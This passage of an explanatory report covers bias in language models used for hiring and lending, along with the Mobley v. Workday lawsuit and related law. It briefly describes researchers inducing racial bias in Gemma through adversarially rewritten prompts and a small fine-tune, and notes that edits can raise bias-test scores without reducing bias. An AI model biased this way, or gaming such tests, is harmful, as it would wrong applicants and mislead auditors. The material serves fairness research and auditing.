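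Karvonen and Marks knew of this failure and built their edit from invented scenarios partly to see whether it would carry over to real résumés. It did, which makes their result more convincing. It is unclear why one edit transferred and the other didn't. Karvonen and Marks used models at least four times as large and changed one direction for each trait at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions at one layer and only at the end of the request. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time. Karvonen and Marks's edit has also been tested only on Black and white applicants, men and women, and résumés from information technology.

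### Tests from 2026 and the need for access

Later experiments suggest that a model can make equal decisions while still representing race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name sounded Black or white. The model approved both groups at equal rates, but the difference between its internal representations of the two versions grew from layer to layer.

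They then pushed the activations towards one race instead of neutralising race. They multiplied the average difference in activations between Black-named and white-named applications by 5 to 40 and added the result to the activations, which overturned nearly every decision at some layers. In Gemma, moving white-named applications towards the Black average changed many decisions, while pushing the other way changed few. Qwen2.5 14B showed the opposite pattern.

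A push that large is far beyond what a name would cause, so it doesn't show that the model treats applicants unfairly in normal use. But the researchers also brought out bias in less artificial ways. They used a second language model to revise the prompt repeatedly, which produced wording that made Gemma biased against applicants with Black names without instructing it to be. Adding fewer than 6,000 trainable parameters to one layer of Gemma, a model with roughly 12 billion parameters, had a similar effect. A lender that adapts a model after it passes an audit therefore needs to audit it again.

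Edits can also have side effects on other kinds of bias. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), researchers deleted individual internal features they had linked to race or gender. One way of choosing the features cut racial bias by 34.2% and accuracy by 2.1%, while another raised racial bias by more than 95%. In a third result, race and gender bias each fell by almost 10%, but bias about education rose by 75.5%. According to *Fairness Pruning* (2026), the more aggressive interventions can make a model lose knowledge from its original training.

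An edit may also improve a model's score on a bias test without making the model less biased. Many of these tests offer "cannot be determined" as an answer, so an edit could improve the score just by making the model choose that answer more often. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) examines this problem in five small models. It separates the direction for stereotypes from the direction for non-committal answers, and compares each edit with random edits of the same size. A hiring test with a yes-or-no answer avoids this problem, though an edit can still change how often the model accepts applicants.

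All these methods need access to the model's internals. An employer who uses Claude, GPT or Gemini through the developer's servers can't change the model's activations, so only the developer could apply such an edit. Employers who run open-weight models themselves can make these edits and combine them with name removal. They would have to rely on evidence from older systems, because the 2026 experiments used models released in 2024 and 2025. No published study seems to have tested such an edit on hiring or housing decisions by a model released in 2026.

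## Hiring software in use and the Workday lawsuit

Researchers can test a language model with thousands of invented applicants, but they can rarely do the same with the software an employer has installed. The vendor and the employer hold the scores, the settings and the applicants' details. Most of what outsiders know about bias in working systems comes from lawsuits, vendors' tests of their own products and legally required audits. None of this evidence has yet shown how often real applicants lose interviews because a language model is biased by race or gender.

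Lawsuits are also scarce. Surveys suggest that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026). But many applicants don't know when software has assessed them. In the most prominent case, *Mobley v. Workday*, job seekers allege that screening tools from Workday, a human resources software company, disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. Workday denies this, and no court has decided who is right.

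### How the case has grown

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleged that employers using its screening tools had rejected all of his 80 to 100 applications. The court dismissed the complaint on January 19, 2024, but let him revise it, as Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) reports.

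Later that year, Judge Rita Lin let part of the revised complaint proceed. She ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it could plausibly be liable as an "agent" of employers that had handed over the job of advancing and rejecting applicants, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She dismissed the claims of intentional race and age bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The case has since rested on disparate impact, which doesn't require intent.

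On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action, a group lawsuit that people have to opt into, limited to age discrimination. Applicants aged 40 and over could join if they had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and been denied a recommendation. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin explained that the plaintiffs needed only to make substantial allegations of a common policy at this stage, because certification only led to a notice inviting others to join. She reasoned that whether the software has a disparate impact on older people can be decided for the whole group at once, even if some employers rely on its recommendations more than others. When Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, Lin replied that "allegedly widespread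 discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." More than 15,000 people have joined.

The plaintiffs then widened the case. In November 2025 they asked to add three named plaintiffs, a federal claim of sex discrimination, and claims of race, sex and age discrimination under California law. Workday argued that California law couldn't protect people who lived elsewhere and had applied for jobs elsewhere. Lin rejected that argument on June 22, 2026. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so the company could be directly liable for its own conduct there, wherever the applicant lived. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe two other parts of the ruling:

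- Lin allowed a disability claim alleging that the software penalises signs of illness, such as patterns of medical leave.
- She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans, because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it and their earlier race claims concerned only Black applicants.

The same lawyers stress in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that this wasn't a final ruling on the merits.

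In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Columbus' BIN 1230, reports that the plaintiffs asked her on September 14 to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin has scheduled the hearing for March 9, 2027.

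| Claim | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact on Black applicants | Continues under federal and California law; no decision yet on a class action |
| Disparate impact on Asian American applicants | Lin dismissed it in June 2026 on procedural grounds |
| Intentional race or age discrimination | Lin dismissed it in 2024 |
| Disparate impact on applicants aged 40 and over | Continues as a preliminary collective, which Workday wants to break up |
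| Disparate impact on women | Continues; no decision yet on a class action |
| Disparate impact on disabled applicants | Continues; no decision yet on a class action |

### Allegations and evidence

Each ruling so far has concerned whether the plaintiffs may bring a claim, so the judge has mostly taken their allegations as true. They allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, so the software learns to favour similar people. They also point out that some rejections arrived within hours, which suggests that no person had read the applications. Workday disputes their account of how it trains its AI, and says that its tools look only at job qualifications and that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

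Mobley's run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offer. If the chance were 2%, as it might be for sought-after jobs, 13% of them would get none. Among millions of applicants, many would have such a run without any discrimination. To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show a significant difference between groups and tie it to a specific practice.

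Workday argues that the plaintiffs haven't done so for age. According to its filings, their expert declined to give an opinion on causation and didn't analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over don't include ages. The company also compared the outcomes plaintiffs reported from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features with those from nearly 500 that hadn't. Employers in both groups had rejected the plaintiffs or failed to reply.

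That comparison weakens an inference from rejections alone, because if applicants fared just as badly with the features off, the features may not have been the reason. But most employers reject or ignore most applicants, so a comparison this coarse could easily miss a moderate effect. The filings don't give the figures that would matter, which are the rejection rates by age or race with the features on and off.

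Workday also says it tests its products rigorously to make sure they don't harm protected groups, but outsiders can't check this. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, a magistrate judge refused on May 29, 2026, to make the company hand over its bias-testing data. The judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data, which Workday's lawyers had curated. The best evidence about the tools may therefore stay out of the case.

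### Whether the disputed tools use language models

The public descriptions of Workday's tools don't identify a language model in any of them. The November filings name three features:

- **Candidate Skills Match** extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports a match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".
- **Spotlight** measures how well an application fits an opening.
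- **Fetch** finds past applicants who might suit a new opening.

Either a language model or older software that picks out skills from a list could do all of this. Workday says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which to use and how to configure them. The 2025 order also discusses Workday Assessment Connector, a product that the plaintiffs allege uses machine learning to detect when an employer disfavours a protected group, then recommends fewer people from that group. Workday told the court that the product only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but offered no evidence for this at the time.

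The experiments on GPT, Claude and other chatbots are therefore not evidence for or against Workday. For example, Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that software could have inferred his race from it. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, four language models favoured applicants linked to Morehouse or Howard. A screening tool trained on an employer's past choices might instead disfavour them, or give the college no weight.

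### People who follow biased advice

Workday's main defence is that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. Many employers likewise rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Lin thinks a tool can take part in a decision without making the final choice, and experimental evidence supports her caution.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested human review in *No Thoughts Just AI* by having 528 people screen résumés for 16 high- and low-status occupations. Names and memberships signalled whether candidates were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Each participant first screened résumés alone, then did further rounds with recommendations from a simulated AI system set to favour one racial group or none.

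When people worked alone or with unbiased recommendations, they chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured a group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of their choices. They could be swayed even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites the experiment as evidence that adding a person doesn't reliably reduce bias.

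The 90% is a maximum, not an average, and the participants weren't filling real vacancies. A recruiter who has to work with the person hired might take more care, but one with hundreds of applications has less time for each and more reason to accept a recommendation.

Occasional disagreement from a human reviewer doesn't remove much of the software's bias. Suppose software compares 100 pairs of equally good candidates, one white and one Black, and recommends the white candidate in 60. A reviewer accepts 90% of the recommendations and reverses the other 10%, regardless of race. The white candidate then wins 54 of those 60 pairs, plus 4 of the other 40, for a total of 58. The gap between the groups shrinks only from 20 choices to 16. To remove it, the reviewer would have to reverse mainly the biased recommendations, and the reasoning that models write does little to help reviewers spot them.

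Human review can't help applicants whom the reviewer never sees. If software ranks 500 applications and a recruiter opens only the top 50, the recruiter can reject someone ranked too high but won't see someone wrongly ranked 400th. An employer could reduce both problems by having recruiters judge a random sample of applications before they see any scores, then comparing their decisions with the software's. Wilson and colleagues found that when participants took a short test of their associations between race and status before screening, they were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes.

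### Rejection by many employers at once

Bias varies among human recruiters. Kline and colleagues found large racial gaps at some companies and almost none at others, so a Black applicant who met bias at one company could do better at the next. If many employers use the same model, or models that make the same mistakes, the applicant may meet the same bias at each one.

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 24% of qualified older applicants and 16% of qualified younger ones. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three reject a particular qualified older applicant is 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24, or 1.4%. If they all use software that makes the same mistakes, the chance is 24%, because an applicant rejected by one employer is rejected by all three.

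| Qualified applicants | Rejected by each employer | Rejected by all three, independent mistakes | Rejected by all three, identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 24% | 1.4% | 24% |
| Younger | 16% | 0.4% | 16% |

The gap between the groups in total exclusion grows from 1 percentage point to 8, although no employer has changed its rejection rates. Each employer has an impact ratio of 76% / 84%, or 0.90, so it would pass the four-fifths rule. An audit of one employer at a time can't detect the difference between the last two columns.

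Bone and colleagues measured this effect in September 2026, in the same experiment that compared ten models before and after post-training. They wrote 760 pairs of applicants for 76 occupations and varied one applicant in each pair across eight combinations of race, gender and age. Every model chose 20 times for each version. They calculated how often the models consistently rejected the same applicant, which they call systemic exclusion.

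Post-training raised the rate of systemic exclusion from 5.6% to 17.3%. The post-trained models were better at choosing applicants whose skills and degrees fitted the job, as an employer would want, so they agreed more often about who was the weaker match. This accounts for part of the increase, so 17.3% is not the rate of unfair rejection.

The differences between groups are better evidence of shared bias. Among post-trained models, systemic exclusion ranged from 12.2% for the least affected combination of race, gender and age to 21.7% for the most affected. Qualifications can't explain the gap because they were the same for every combination. Bone and colleagues attribute it mainly to age. Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence of a shared disadvantage for older applicants than for Black applicants or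 women.

Real hiring is more varied than the experiment. All ten models got the same information in the same format, while employers write their own instructions, use other filters and sometimes choose from hundreds of applicants. Workday's customers, for instance, can switch features on or off. But hiring could vary less if many employers keep a vendor's default settings, and nobody outside the vendors knows how many do.

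### Eightfold's test of its own product

Vendors have real applicants to study. In 2025, Eightfold, whose software matches candidates to jobs, published *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*. The paper uses about 10,000 recent candidate-job pairs to compare the company's specialised matching model with general language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

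They measured accuracy by how reliably a model scored good matches above poor ones. A perfect model would get 1 and a random one 0.5. Eightfold's model got 0.85 and the language models got 0.77. They also calculated impact ratios from the candidates' declared race and gender.

| Lowest impact ratio | Eightfold's model | Best language models |
|---|---|---|
| Any racial group | 0.957 | 0.809 |
| Any combination of race and gender | 0.906 | 0.773 |

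If 50% of the most successful racial group passed, these ratios would mean that about 48% of the least successful group passed with Eightfold's model and 40% with the best language model. Both models would meet the four-fifths rule for race, but the language models would fall below its threshold for combinations of race and gender.

Eightfold tested its own product, chose the data and had a commercial interest in the result. Its model was built for this task, whereas the language models were general-purpose. Even an independent repeat of the test wouldn't show that the language models reacted to race, because the groups' qualifications may have differed too. Sending the same 10,000 applications through each model again with only the names changed would help separate the effect of race from that of qualifications.

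Eightfold also faces a lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, which concerns secrecy more than bias. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the company profiles and scores applicants without adequate disclosure, which may breach consumer-reporting law. That law lets people see and dispute reports about them, so if the plaintiffs win, applicants could get information they now have to sue for.

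### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring a public test. Since July 5, 2023, employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring decisions have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates in advance. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The ratios don't cover age or disability, so an audit wouldn't address the certified part of the Workday case.

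For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 white and 100 Black applicants, and 51 white and 49 Black applicants are above the median. The impact ratio is 49 / 51, or 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are white and 6 Black, the ratio among those interviewed is 6 / 14, or 0.43, but the published figure would still be 0.96.

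In December 2025 the state comptroller found that the city's enforcement had been "ineffective" from July 2023 to June 2025. Officials had misdirected complaints and reviewed published audits only superficially. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could therefore owe up to $44,000.

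### Federal and state employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans race and sex discrimination in employment, whether a person or a program makes the decision. It covers disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact part. An executive order of April 23, 2025 directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory. Before the order, the EEOC had supported Mobley's case, citing guidance on hiring software that it later deleted. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), the federal government went further than the order in a June 2026 memo, arguing that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII.

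Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither the order nor the memo can repeal that provision. Applicants can still sue, as Mobley has, but they have to suspect bias first and then obtain the data to prove it, without an agency to investigate for them.

Some states have added rules of their own:

- **Illinois** has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions since January 1, 2026. Its law also bars employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits.
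- **Connecticut** has, since October 1, 2026, barred employers from defending a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool. From October 1, 2027, they will also have to give notice of such tools, including their purpose and the kinds of data they use.
- **Colorado** passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a new act that the governor signed on May 14, 2026.
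- **California** applies its general employment discrimination law, the one at issue in the June 2026 Workday ruling, to automated decisions. Rules in force since October 2025 require employers to keep the data from such systems for four years, which should make future claims easier to test.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union instead places duties on the developer before a product reaches employers. Its AI Act classes software for recruitment and selection as high-risk. Developers must document how they manage risks, check the quality of their data, explain the system to its users and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act also requires that overseers be able to recognise their own tendency to rely too much on a system's output, the weakness that Wilson and colleagues found. The Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or prescribe a test for one.

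The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for recruitment software, until December 2027 at the latest. Under that proposal, European employers could keep using products that developers have not yet had to document in this way.

| Rule | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Unequal selection rates by race and sex | Age and disability bias, and gaps only among top scorers |
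| EU AI Act | Problems that developers find in their own checks | Bias that their chosen tests don't cover |
| Title VII | Intentional discrimination or disparate impact, once an applicant sues and obtains data | Bias that applicants never suspect |
| Illinois law | Discriminatory effects, once someone complains | Bias that applicants never suspect |
| Connecticut law | The use of a tool, once the notice rules start in 2027 | Whether the tool is biased |

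None of these rules specifically requires a correspondence audit. A model could therefore satisfy New York's auditors even if applicants' names changed its decisions in many individual cases, as long as the changes balanced out across groups.

Connecticut's law gives employers a reason to run such tests, because the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when it reviews a claim. Testing doesn't guarantee protection, and an employer that wants credit for its tests would have to disclose them. Workday, by contrast, has so far been able to describe its testing as rigorous while keeping the data private.
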